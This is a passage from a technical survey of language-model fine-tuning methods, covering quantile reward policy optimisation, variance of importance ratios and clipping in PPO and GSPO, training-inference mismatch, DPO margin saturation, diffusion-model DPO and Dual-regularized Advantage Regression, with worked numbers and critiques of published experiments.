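Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), the method of Matrenok and colleagues, changes the scores so that Z is known in advance. It replaces each score with its quantile q, the share of reference responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response that beats or equals 90% of the reference's responses gets 0.9. If scores never tie, the quantiles of reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt and every reward model. Z is then a simple integral:

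Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

The loss is the squared difference between β log(π_θ/π_ref) and q − β log Z, where Z is the same for every prompt. Each loss term uses a single response, which can come from any model.

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and β log Z is 0.77. A response should therefore gain probability only if it ranks in the top 23% of what the reference would have written. The median response has a target log-ratio of (0.5 − 0.77)/0.1 = −2.7, so it should become about fifteen times less likely. The best possible response has a target of 2.3 and should become ten times as likely. In general the largest increase is close to 1/β:

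| β | Break-even quantile | Target log-ratio of the median response | Largest increase in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | −0.04 | 1.6 times |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | −2.7 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | −45 | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 0.993 | −493 | 1,000 times |
| 0.0003 | 0.998 | −1,659 | 3,333 times |

The target therefore requires most training responses to lose probability if they come from the reference. Matrenok and colleagues observed this at every β they tried on the reference's own responses. In a stored preference dataset, the chosen responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. At β = 0.1, the probability of the chosen responses dipped and then rose while that of the rejected ones fell, as the break-even point of 0.77 implies. At β = 0.01 and below, both fell.

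For small β, the target is close to that of best-of-n fine-tuning with n ≈ 1/β + 1. Using log q as the score would match that target exactly, with Z = β/(β + 1). Any other increasing function f of the quantile works if the integral of exp(f(u)/β) is finite, so a developer could choose f to restore a bell-shaped distribution of scores. Matrenok and colleagues prove that the choice of f hardly affects the target when β is small and f has a finite value and a positive slope at 1. In preliminary runs, log q nevertheless did slightly worse than q, which suggests that how training approached the target mattered as well as the target itself.

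### What quantiles discard

Quantiles preserve the order of the scores but not their size. This protects against outliers, since A's quantile is the same whether it scores 2 or 20. But a prompt whose responses score 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01 also gets the same targets as the running example, so QRPO amplifies reward-model errors on near-ties, much as dividing by each prompt's standard deviation does.

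Quantiles also don't distinguish between responses that score at least as high as all the reference samples, because they all get a quantile of 1. This happens often when a stronger model wrote the training data, or once the policy has moved well past the reference. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference and starting another round. With fixed scores, N rounds at a given β would have the same optimum as one round at β/N, but quantiles change with the reference. Two rounds at β = 0.1 with fresh quantiles can raise the best response's probability up to a hundredfold, compared with twentyfold for one round at β = 0.05.

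The formula for Z fails when responses can tie in score. Suppose A, B, C and D are the only responses and the reference gives each a probability of 0.25. Their quantiles are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, since tied scores count in full. At β = 0.1, the formula would multiply A's probability by ten, to 2.5, which is impossible. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues instead estimate the probability of each value by sampling and compute Z as a sum. In this example, Z is about 6,000 and the target probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.92, 0.08, 0.006 and 0.0005.

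Even with the right Z, quantiles work poorly for right-or-wrong rewards because the hardest problems would hardly improve. If the reference solves a problem with probability p, a correct answer has quantile 1 and a wrong one has quantile 1 − p, so the gap between them is p. At β = 0.1, the target success rate is 8% for a problem the reference solves 5% of the time and 99% for one it solves half the time. Counting ties as half would make the gap 0.5 for every problem. Matrenok and colleagues derived the version for rewards that take only a few values but left testing it to later work.

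### The cost of reference samples

QRPO does the sampling before training. The developer generates n responses to each prompt from the reference model, scores them, and uses the scores to estimate the quantiles of the training responses. The chat experiments used one reference response for each of the 98,000 training prompts in Magpie-Air and three for each of the roughly 61,000 in UltraFeedback, which added about 183,000 generations for UltraFeedback. The samples can also serve as training data.

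The standard error of an estimated quantile is √(q(1 − q)/n), which can't exceed 0.5/√n. With 20 samples it is 0.09 near the break-even point, so at β = 0.1 the target log-ratio is typically off by 0.9. This is usable, unlike the direct estimate of Z, but imprecise. Reducing the error in the log-ratio to 0.1 would take about 1,800 samples per prompt, and a hundred times as many at β = 0.01.

More samples helped in practice when the training responses came from the reference model. When they came from a stronger model, one to three samples were nearly enough, because most training responses scored near or above the top of the reference model's range. Training on the reference model's own responses worked better than training on the stronger model's at β = 0.1, but the best results overall came from the stronger model's responses at β = 0.003.

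With one reference response, QRPO's quantile can only be 0 or 1. It shows only whether the training response scored higher than the reference response, which is the same information as a preference label. In this case QRPO uses less information about the size of a score difference than REBEL does, although Matrenok and colleagues present it as a way to learn from absolute scores.

### The QRPO experiments

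Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods (QRPO, DPO, REBEL and SimPO). For chat, they started from a Llama 8B model and Mistral 7B, both fine-tuned but not yet trained on rewards, and used ArmoRM for the scores. For each combination of model and dataset, they tried every method with three learning rates, three values of β and six versions of the data. The versions differed in whether the model first had SFT on the chosen responses, and in whether training used stored responses or new ones from the model. They chose the best checkpoint on one half of the test prompts and reported results on the other half, a safeguard they say earlier work on offline training lacked. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent.

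| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |

QRPO is first or tied for first in every column, but it leads SimPO by at most 2.8 points. Before the correction for length, DPO had a higher win rate than QRPO with Mistral on both Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback, and SimPO had a higher one on Magpie-Air. The error bars come from repeatedly sampling answers from one trained model, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs. REBEL's results are a weak test of the published algorithm, because Matrenok and colleagues ran only one round with a fixed reference.

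These runs are also weak evidence about the theory behind QRPO. The best Llama model on Magpie-Air used β = 0.0003 and one reference sample. With these settings, a response that beats the sample starts with a push of +0.002, and one that loses to it starts with a push of −0.998, about 410 times as strong. Training therefore consists almost entirely of pushing down losing responses, whose log-ratios never get near their target of about −3,300. The selected checkpoint came from step 160 of about 760. Replacing the exact β log Z of 0.998 with 1 would change almost nothing. REBEL's best run in the same setting used β = 10^−6, which turns a score gap of 0.01 into a target margin of 10,000 nats. For both methods, the learning rate and the stopping point determined how far the policy moved.

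Matrenok and colleagues explain that the policy improves in this regime because lowering the probability of bad responses more than that of good ones happens to raise the probability of even better responses that aren't in the data. With small β, they saw quick gains followed by a sharp decline, and they advise against such settings for models that must do many tasks.

The coding experiment used a larger β of 0.01 and 20 reference samples. The data were 2,641 LeetCode problems, and the reward was the share of test cases a program passed. After SFT on correct solutions, each method trained on the model's own programs.

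| Method | Tests passed, selection half (%) | Tests passed, reported half (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| SFT on correct solutions | 21.5 | 18.8 |
| SimPO | 28.0 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 30.1 | 26.1 |
| DPO | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| QRPO | 31.6 | 32.7 |

On the reported half, QRPO leads DPO by 2.5 points, but on the other half they are level. Each half has only about 114 problems, and SimPO and REBEL each lost at least 4 points between the halves, so the lead could easily come from the choice of problems. Matrenok and colleagues attribute the lead to the information lost when scores are converted to preferences. That loss can't explain why REBEL did worse than DPO, since only REBEL uses the size of the score gaps. They also treat the pass rate as continuous, which is doubtful for a model that passes a fifth of the tests, since many of its programs probably tie at zero.

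To measure length bias, Matrenok and colleagues took answers from each method's best Llama model on Magpie-Air and plotted β log(π_θ/π_ref) against how much longer each answer was than the reference model's usual answers to the same prompt. DPO and SimPO showed a clear upward trend, while QRPO and REBEL showed almost none. They attribute this to a length correction in ArmoRM's scores, which is lost when the scores are converted to preference labels.

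The trend may not measure a preference for long answers. A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and each token in text sampled from the trained policy adds a positive amount on average, so longer answers tend to have larger sums even without such a preference. The AlpacaEval results also complicate the claim. Correcting for length lowered the win rate of QRPO's Llama model trained on UltraFeedback from 65.6% to 49.8%, which suggests that its answers were long. The same correction raised DPO's win rate from 34.3% to 39.4%.

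### Use in the Apertus models

*Apertus* (2025), the report on an open family of Swiss language models, contains the largest test of QRPO outside the original paper. The developers found QRPO and DPO about equal at 8 billion parameters and QRPO better at 70 billion, and they adopted a length-normalised version of QRPO for both general preferences and constitutional values. The test isn't fully independent, because the Swiss AI Initiative supported both projects. With length normalisation, QRPO no longer targets π* exactly, because the formula for π* applies to the log-probability of the whole response.

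The developers returned to DPO for the next generation. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), they trained the 8-billion-parameter model on fresh responses. At 70 billion parameters, this alone produced short, brittle answers, so they ran DPO on stored data first. They then used a self-distillation method for alignment with the project's charter. Since the recipe now includes fresh sampling and labels from a judge model, the switch doesn't show that QRPO's loss was worse.

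## Controlling the variance of likelihood ratios

Most of the methods so far compare the likelihood of a response under two models, and these comparisons become less reliable as responses get longer. The importance ratio π_θ(y|x)/μ(y|x), which corrects for training on responses from another model, multiplies the gradient, and its variance can grow exponentially with length. The pairwise margin in a preference loss is a difference of logarithms, so its spread grows only with the square root of length. Random error is a separate problem that arises when the training code can only estimate a model's likelihoods. Drawing more samples reduces that error, but it doesn't reduce the variance of an importance ratio that the code computes exactly.

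### How the importance ratio grows with length

The logarithm of the importance ratio is a sum with one term for each of the T tokens:

log [π_θ(y|x)/μ(y|x)] = Σ_i ℓ_i, where ℓ_i = log π_θ(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_{i−1}) − log μ(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_{i−1})

If the terms are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, their sum has variance s²T. The earlier calculation for exponential weights then gives an effective sample fraction of exp(−s²T). The table uses s = 0.05, so the two models' probabilities for a token typically differ by about 5%.

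| Tokens | Standard deviation of the log-ratio | Effective fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| 4,000 | 3.2 | 0.00005 |

The ratio always averages 1 over the sampling policy's responses, but at 4,000 tokens the median ratio is e^−5 ≈ 0.007. Half of the average comes from responses with ratios above e^5 ≈ 148, and only about one response in 1,270 has a ratio that high. A gradient computed from a few dozen responses is therefore usually much too small and occasionally enormous.

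It is partly reasonable to assume independence. Given the tokens so far, each term's deviation from its expected value averages zero, so deviations at different positions are uncorrelated. But the two models disagree more on some responses than on others. If half of the responses have a variance of 0.001 per token and half have 0.004, the average is still 0.0025, but the effective fraction at 1,000 tokens falls from 0.08 to 0.035. Tails heavier than a normal distribution's lower it further. The formula also assumes a large sample.

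Raising the ratio to a power α below 1 changes the effective fraction to exp(−α²s²T). With α = 0.1, the fraction is still 0.90 at 4,000 tokens. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) derives such a weight from an objective that penalises distance from both the original model π_0 and the current policy π_t. The method is SFT on responses from π_t, each weighted by (π_0/π_t)^α exp(A/β), where A is the advantage.

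This introduces a bias, because each round's target is proportional to π_0^α π_t^(1−α) exp(A/β). If every round reaches its target, the policy settles at one proportional to π_0 exp(A/(αβ)), which is the usual target with β replaced by αβ. Setting α to 0.1 to reduce the variance therefore also weakens the pull towards the original model tenfold.

### Clipping each token

PPO and GRPO avoid the product by giving each token its own ratio. They generate a batch of responses and usually split it into minibatches for several updates, so the policy changes while it trains on the batch. If π_old is the policy that wrote the batch and ρ_i is π_θ/π_old for token i, they maximise the average over tokens of

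min(ρ_i A, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where clip replaces a value outside the two limits with the nearer limit. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good response stops contributing once its ratio rises above 1.2, and a token in a bad response stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. Past these points the minimum is a constant, so its gradient is zero. Clipping stops further pushes but never pulls a token back.

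The limits also don't cap the ratio when the advantage is negative and the token has become more likely since sampling. If response D has an advantage of −1.34 and one of its tokens has tripled in probability, that token gets a weight of about −4. Some implementations add an upper limit on the ratio for this case.

Token ratios are stable because they leave out most of the correction. Each one corrects for the choice of a single token but not for the probability of reaching that point in the response. With s = 0.05 and 1,000 tokens, the omitted factors would typically multiply or divide the weight by about five. Omitting them introduces a bias, and clipping adds a second one by removing the tokens whose probabilities have already moved furthest in the intended direction.

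*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a compromise that multiplies the ratios of all tokens up to the current one. The paper describes this cumulative ratio as unbiased and less variable than the full product. It corrects for the earlier tokens, but some bias remains when a reward model gives one score per response, because that score also depends on the later tokens, which the old policy generated.

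### One ratio per response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the correction should apply to the same unit as the reward. Their method, GSPO, gives each response a single ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

ρ̄(y) = [π_θ(y|x)/π_old(y|x)]^(1/T)

Either all of the response's tokens then contribute or none do. Taking the mean shrinks the standard deviation of the log-ratio from s√T to s/√T, or from 1.6 to 0.0016 in the example with 1,000 tokens. The clipping range has to shrink too. The GSPO experiments set its limits 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO.

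The exponent 1/T removes nearly all of the variance, but also nearly all of the correction. Suppose D has 1,000 tokens and has become e² ≈ 7.4 times less likely since the old policy generated it. Its exact ratio is 0.14, but its GSPO ratio is 0.998. Since D's advantage is negative and 0.998 is below the lower limit of 0.9997, D drops out of the update. If A had become less likely by the same factor, it would have the same ratio but stay in the update with 99.8% of its weight. GSPO is therefore close to REINFORCE with a rule for discarding responses. For failures, this rule resembles the taper that Le Roux and colleagues use, but with an abrupt cutoff.

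An experiment in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* supports this interpretation. On the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B, versions of GSPO with and without the ratio as a weight had mostly overlapping learning curves, so the benefit probably came from the clipping.

Zheng and colleagues split each batch into four minibatches and compared GSPO with GRPO on a model of the same family. GSPO trained stably and did better on competition mathematics and programming with the same compute. It did so despite clipping about a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO clipped, which they take as evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. Their theoretical argument against GRPO is less convincing. They object that GRPO draws only one token from each next-token distribution, while importance sampling relies on many samples. But an importance weight on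 a single sample is already unbiased, and the noise averages out over the many tokens in a batch.

Five months later, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, gave a justification for token ratios in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*. They write each token ratio as 1 + δ_i, so the product of the ratios is 1 + Σδ_i plus terms that multiply two or more δ's. If those terms are negligible, the token-level gradient approximates the gradient for whole responses. They are small only when s√T is well below 1, which for s = 0.05 means responses much shorter than 400 tokens. Long reasoning traces therefore need a smaller gap between the two policies for this approximation to hold.

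*VESPO* (2026) points out that GSPO's normalised ratio is biased and still needs hard clipping, and *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) warns that narrow clipping limits like GSPO's can slow learning. The limits also allow larger changes in the log-probability of longer responses. A bad response's log-probability can fall by 0.03 nats if it has 100 tokens, and by 1.2 nats if it has 4,000, before the lower limit takes effect.

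### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Even a response just generated by the current policy may need a correction. Developers usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two programs round numbers differently and add them in different orders, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token under the same weights. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces these differences token by token with Qwen3-8B.

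If μ is the policy as the sampling program computes it and π_old is the same model in the training program, the importance ratio has two factors:

π_θ/μ = (π_old/μ) × (π_θ/π_old)

The factor π_old/μ measures numerical mismatch, and π_θ/π_old measures how outdated the samples are. PPO's clipping usually applies only to the second factor. *QaRL* (2026) multiplies the update by the mismatch factor separately.

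Numerical mismatch is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference or a training step can change which experts a token reaches. In the GSPO experiments, each update of a 48-layer model changed about 10% of the experts that the same response activated. One remedy, routing replay, records the experts each token reached and reuses them during training. In those experiments, GRPO needed routing replay to converge, while GSPO converged without it.

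The later study by Zheng and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. When each batch was used for only one update, a plain policy gradient with token ratios was the most stable method. Training with several updates per batch needed both clipping and routing replay. Replay introduces its own bias because it trains the model with experts that the router would no longer select. *PR2* (2026) notes that the recorded routes become outdated after a few updates on the same batch and tries to predict the new ones.

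A single token can also have an extreme ratio. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write p for the training program's probability of a token, q for the sampling program's, and d for the difference between their log-odds. Then

p/q = p + (1 − p) exp(d)

A difference of d = 1 gives a ratio of 1.86 when p is 0.5 but only 1.02 when p is 0.99. Their measurements on a trained mixture-of-experts model imply that correcting single tokens exactly would leave an effective fraction of only about 4%, because of rare large values of d.

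Developers therefore often truncate the ratio at a cap C, which limits the variance but gives too little weight to tokens that the sampler underestimates. This bias mainly affects uncertain tokens. With C = 2, truncation begins at exp(d) = 3 when p is 0.5 and at exp(d) = 101 when p is 0.99. Yu and colleagues instead use the cap 1 + λ(1 − p), so that truncation begins at the same d for every token. Their cap gave the best average on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they tested. However, the method needs a minimum value for 1 − p. Without one, the cap for near-certain tokens acted on rounding errors in the stored log-probabilities, and average accuracy fell from 34.78% to 29.02%.

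Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tested numerical mismatch and outdated samples separately. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. One sampler ran at low (8-bit) precision, and the other kept the model's initial weights throughout. The table gives accuracy in percent after training. The model started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% with matching samples.

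| Correction | Low-precision sampler | Outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Token ratio, truncated at 2 | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centring | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Truncated ratio and score centring | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Score centring subtracts the average of ∇_θ log π_θ over the sampler's distribution at each position. This average would be zero if the sampler and the policy agreed, which is also why a baseline leaves the expected on-policy gradient unchanged. Centring is enough when the mismatch comes from low-precision arithmetic, because that mismatch stays about the same size. With an outdated sampler, however, each biased update moves the policy further from the sampler, which makes the next update more biased.

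Truncated ratios slow this loop only while most ratios stay near 1. On Qwen3-1.7B with the outdated sampler, the effective fraction of tokens fell below one half at step 11, three steps earlier than expected under a normal distribution. Training with truncated ratios began to diverge at the same step and finished at 0.5% accuracy. Li and colleagues propose a method that removes the numerical mismatch by centring, clips the ratio π_θ/π_old and updates the sampler's weights once the effective fraction falls below one half. It reached 51.9%, compared with 57.6% for matching samples. On the smaller model, it only equalled truncated ratios combined with centring.

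Without the weight refresh, two of the three runs on the larger model collapsed, although the policy's divergence looked normal when measured on text from the sampler. The policy had moved towards text that the old sampler rarely produced, where token-level corrections have little data. The runs were short and used only one puzzle, and the sampler wouldn't become this outdated in most training systems, so the accuracies may not carry over to larger runs.

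The low-precision results also cast doubt on Zheng and colleagues' suggestion in the GSPO paper that a whole-response ratio tolerates numerical mismatch well enough to use the sampler's probabilities directly. Random differences cancel over a long response, but the average of log(π_old/μ) over the sampler's own tokens is minus a KL divergence, which doesn't cancel. At low precision, Li and colleagues measured a mismatch of about 0.02 nats per token, more than sixty times the distance from 1 to GSPO's lower clipping limit. With a mismatch that large, clipping would remove nearly every bad response before the first update. At the usual 16 bits, the mismatch was below 0.001, which may be small enough.

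### Margins on long pairs

In the DPO gradient, the pairwise margin appears only in the factor σ(−βm), which stays between 0 and 1. A pair of long responses therefore can't dominate the gradient the way a large importance ratio does, but its contribution can fall almost to zero.

Let s now be the standard deviation of a token's log-ratio between the policy and the reference. If two responses have T tokens each, their margin has a standard deviation of s√(2T), again assuming independence. The table uses β = 1, s = 0.05 and normally distributed margins that average zero. (With β = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the shares of saturated pairs would be the same.)

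| Tokens per response | Standard deviation of the margin | Pairs with a factor below 0.05 or above 0.95 | Standard deviation after length normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.003% | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 19% | 0.002 |
| 4,000 | 4.5 | 51% | 0.001 |

For pairs of long responses, changes that the policy learned from other prompts can push the margin so far in either direction that the sigmoid saturates, and the pair gets almost no update or almost the full one.

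Changes that have the same sign at every token add up faster still, in proportion to T. Suppose training raises the log-probability of each token in the winner by 0.01 and lowers that of each token in the loser by the same amount. The margin is then 2 nats for responses of 100 tokens and 80 nats for responses of 4,000. At β = 0.1, the DPO factor falls from 0.5 to 0.45 for the short pair and to 0.0003 for the long one. Long pairs can therefore dominate the first steps, because their gradients sum over more tokens, and then contribute very little once the factor shrinks.

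Saturation on a long pair isn't necessarily a mistake. The target margin is the score gap divided by β, regardless of length, so a long pair needs a smaller change per token to reach it. Saturation is harmful when the margin comes from unrelated changes, or when the pair is still far from its target.

Length normalisation divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens before subtracting. The random spread then shrinks with length, as the last column shows, and developers need a much larger β to compensate. For two responses of T tokens, the normalised loss is the ordinary loss with β/T in place of β. If training fits the score gaps exactly, the policy becomes

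π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(|y| (r(x,y) − c(x))/β)

where |y| is the number of tokens and c(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The length of a response is now part of the target. Suppose there are only four possible responses, equally likely under the reference, and β = 100. Two have 100 tokens and score 1 and 0, and two have 200 tokens and also score 1 and 0. The long good response ends with a probability of 0.47 and the short good one with 0.34, although they have the same score. The bad ones end with 0.06 if long and 0.13 if short. The ordinary target at β = 1 would give each good response 0.37. Normalisation keeps long pairs from saturating, but it also makes the policy favour long good responses over equally good short ones.

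### Logistic and squared losses with noisy margins

A squared loss such as REBEL's doesn't saturate, because its gradient with respect to βm is proportional to the distance between βm and the target. If βm contains noise that averages zero and is unrelated to the target, the noise cancels out of the average gradient. Individual gradients can still be very large, however, and a few extreme margins can dominate a batch.

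The logistic loss limits the factor that scales each pair's gradient, but noise in the estimated margin biases the average of that factor. At βm = 3, the factor is 0.05 without noise. Noise in βm with a standard deviation of 3 raises the average to about 0.2, because draws that underestimate the margin raise the factor more than draws that overestimate it lower it. The updates therefore stay larger on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. This matters little with hard labels, since the loss always favors a larger margin, but with soft labels it can change the margin at which the updates average to zero.

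The squared loss tends to give longer pairs more weight. In the table above, the average squared margin is 0.5 at 100 tokens and 20 at 4,000, so for near-ties the long pairs contribute forty times as much to the loss. Dividing each pair's squared error by the variance expected for its length reduces this imbalance without changing any pair's target. With this correction, the squared loss seems the better choice when score gaps are accurate and noise is moderate, but the logistic loss is safer when some margins are very wrong.

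### Estimated likelihoods in diffusion language models

An ordinary language model computes a response's log-probability by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the margin contains no sampling error. A masked diffusion model starts with every token hidden and fills the tokens in over several steps, in no fixed order, so the log-probability is no longer a simple sum. Training code replaces it with the evidence lower bound (ELBO), an average over random masking levels and random choices of which tokens to hide. Computing this average exactly would take too long, so the code estimates it from a few draws.

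Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, apply DPO to LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. They replace βm with a score built from four estimates:

ŝ = β [B̂_θ(y_w) − B̂_ref(y_w) − B̂_θ(y_l) + B̂_ref(y_l)]

where B̂ is the estimated ELBO of the winner or loser under the policy or the reference. The estimate ŝ is correct on average, but the loss −log σ(ŝ) is not, because the logistic loss is curved. Zhu and colleagues prove that the bias in the loss is at most the standard deviation of ŝ, averaged over pairs. They also prove that the extra variance per pair is at most four times the variance of ŝ. The slope of log σ never exceeds 1, so an error in ŝ causes at most an equally large error in the loss.

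Both bounds are loose. The same argument about the slope gives the variance bound with a constant of 1 instead of 4. The curvature of log σ never exceeds 1/4, so the bias is at most an eighth of the variance. If ŝ has a variance of 1, this limits the bias to 0.125, while the published bound allows 1, which is more than the loss of 0.69 at the start of training. With a squared loss, the bias would equal the full variance of ŝ, and training could lower the loss by making the policy's estimates less variable instead of fitting the scores.

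The method, variance-reduced preference optimisation, reduces the variance of ŝ in three steps:

1. Draw more samples for each ELBO. The variance falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of draws.
2. Use a different masking level, or timestep, for every draw. Several masks at one level average out the choice of hidden tokens but not the choice of level.
3. Use the same levels and masks for the policy and the reference. Errors common to both then cancel in the subtraction.

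At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so using the same random draws for both gives a score of exactly zero, while separate draws would give pure noise. Zhu and colleagues call this sharing of draws antithetic sampling, but statisticians usually call it common random numbers and use "antithetic" for negatively correlated draws.

They trained LLaDA for one epoch on 350,000 preference pairs with n = 8. The resulting model, LLaDA 1.5, scored higher on all nine benchmarks than its predecessor, which had only supervised fine-tuning. It gained 4.7 points on GSM8K, 4.0 on IFEval (instruction following) and 3.6 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), but only 0.4 on MATH. The table shows how the variance-reduction steps affected scores on three of the benchmarks.

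| Training | Variance of ŝ | Gradient variance | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 level, 1 mask | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 1 level, 4 masks | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4 levels, 1 mask each | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 levels, 1 mask each | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 levels, 1 mask each, separate draws | 2183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

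Preference training with a single draw gains 1.5 points on GSM8K, and going from one draw to eight adds another 3.2, for a total of 4.7. On Arena-Hard, a single draw gains 3.5 of the total 4.3 points. On HumanEval, the difference between one draw and eight is 1.8 points, which is only three of the 164 problems.

Separate draws raised the variance of ŝ about a thousandfold, yet GSM8K accuracy fell by less than a point and the Arena-Hard score was the highest. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because separate draws expose the model to more varied data. The bounded logistic factor may also have helped by keeping the gradient variance at 10.6, below the 13.0 for a single shared draw. Gradient variance tracks the GSM8K results better than the variance of ŝ does.

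Eight draws also take about eight times the computation of one, although Zhu and colleagues put the total below 0.5% of the computation used in pre-training. The extra passes show the model more masked versions of each response, which could help even if variance didn't matter. Comparing four masks at one level with one mask at each of four levels avoids this problem because both use the same computation. Spreading the draws over four levels gained 1.4 points on GSM8K, 3.0 on HumanEval and 0.1 on Arena-Hard. These differences are small enough that confirming them would require repeated training runs.

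## Choosing which responses to train on and when to sample again

A developer can generate training responses once and store them, generate a new batch every so often, or generate fresh responses for every update. This choice affects the noise in importance ratios. It also determines which responses the policy is trained on, how much of the computing budget goes to generation and, with some methods, which target the policy moves towards.

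| | Stored responses | Periodic resampling | Fresh responses for every update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | one round of generation, which many training runs can share | a few large rounds, easy to run in parallel | generation before every update |
| Coverage | fixed by the model that wrote the responses | follows the policy with a delay | follows the policy |
| Staleness | grows throughout training | grows until the next round | almost none |

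Resampling can be very infrequent. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that makes 4,096 updates but generates responses only four times. Ordinary GRPO with four updates per batch would stop to generate 1,024 times over the same number of updates. With so few rounds of generation, the generation program can release its memory while the trainer works through the stored responses and their recorded log-probabilities.

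Resampling costs far more if people, rather than a reward model, have to judge every new batch. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) therefore studies how to combine stored preferences with a smaller number of new ones.

### How repeated rounds sharpen the policy

In the first round, RWR samples from the starting model π_0 and fits a policy proportional to π_0 exp(r/β). The second round samples from that policy and multiplies it by exp(r/β) again. With exact fitting, k rounds give

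π_k(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) exp(k r(x,y)/β)

Three rounds at β = 1 therefore have the same target as one round at β = 1/3. In the running example, A's probability starts at 0.25 and rises to 0.64, 0.86 and 0.95 over the three rounds. The divergence from the starting model after each round is 0.44, 0.93 and 1.18. Each round limits only the distance from the previous policy, so the constraint keeping the policy near the starting model weakens as rounds are added.

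The same drift affects DPO if the developer replaces the reference with the latest policy at every round. Keeping π_0 as the reference in the DPO loss prevents this drift. RWR has no reference in its loss, so its weights have to restore the pull toward π_0.

### Two penalties in Direct Advantage Regression

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, add a penalty for leaving the starting model to the usual penalty for leaving the current policy π_t. They call the method DAR. In the ICLR 2026 version, He and colleagues rename it Dual-regularized Advantage Regression and write the objective as

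E_{y∼π}[A(x,y)] − β [α KL(π || π_0) + (1 − α) KL(π || π_t)]

where A is the advantage, β sets the total strength of the penalties and α is the share that goes to the starting model. (The 2025 version gives each penalty its own coefficient. These equal αβ and (1 − α)β in the later notation.)

Two KL penalties with the same first argument combine into one. Up to a constant, the bracket is the divergence from a normalised version of π_0^α π_t^(1−α), so the standard solution applies with this mixture as the reference:

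π*(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x)^α π_t(y|x)^(1−α) exp(A(x,y)/β)

The training responses come from π_t, so dividing by π_t gives their weights in the SFT loss:

w(x,y) = [π_0(y|x)/π_t(y|x)]^α · exp(A(x,y)/β)

The first factor, the regularisation weight, favours responses that have become less likely than they were under the starting model, and the second is the advantage weight. Suppose one round has moved the probabilities of responses A to D in the running example to 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. A second round of RWR at β = 1 would give A about 20 times D's weight. DAR with α = 0.5 would give A 4.5 times D's weight, because A has gained probability and D has lost it.

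The training loop has five steps:

1. Sample K responses to each prompt from the current policy. The experiments used K = 4.
2. Score the responses and subtract the mean score of each group.
3. Standardise the resulting advantages over the whole batch.
4. Multiply the two weights and cap the product at 20.
5. Minimise the weighted SFT loss, then sample again from the updated policy.

The experiments split each batch of 512 into four updates of 128. Unlike the RWR procedure that normalises weights within each prompt, DAR uses the capped weights directly, so prompts with widely spread scores count for more.

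### Where repeated DAR ends

The limit of repeated DAR, the ordinary target with αβ in place of β, follows from the update formula. The derivation isn't from He and colleagues. It assumes that every round fits its target exactly, that the scores stay fixed and that no weight reaches the cap. Dividing the target by π_0 and taking logarithms gives

log(π_{t+1}/π_0) = (1 − α) log(π_t/π_0) + r/β + constant

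The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it only affects normalisation. Starting from π_0, where the log-ratio is zero, t rounds give

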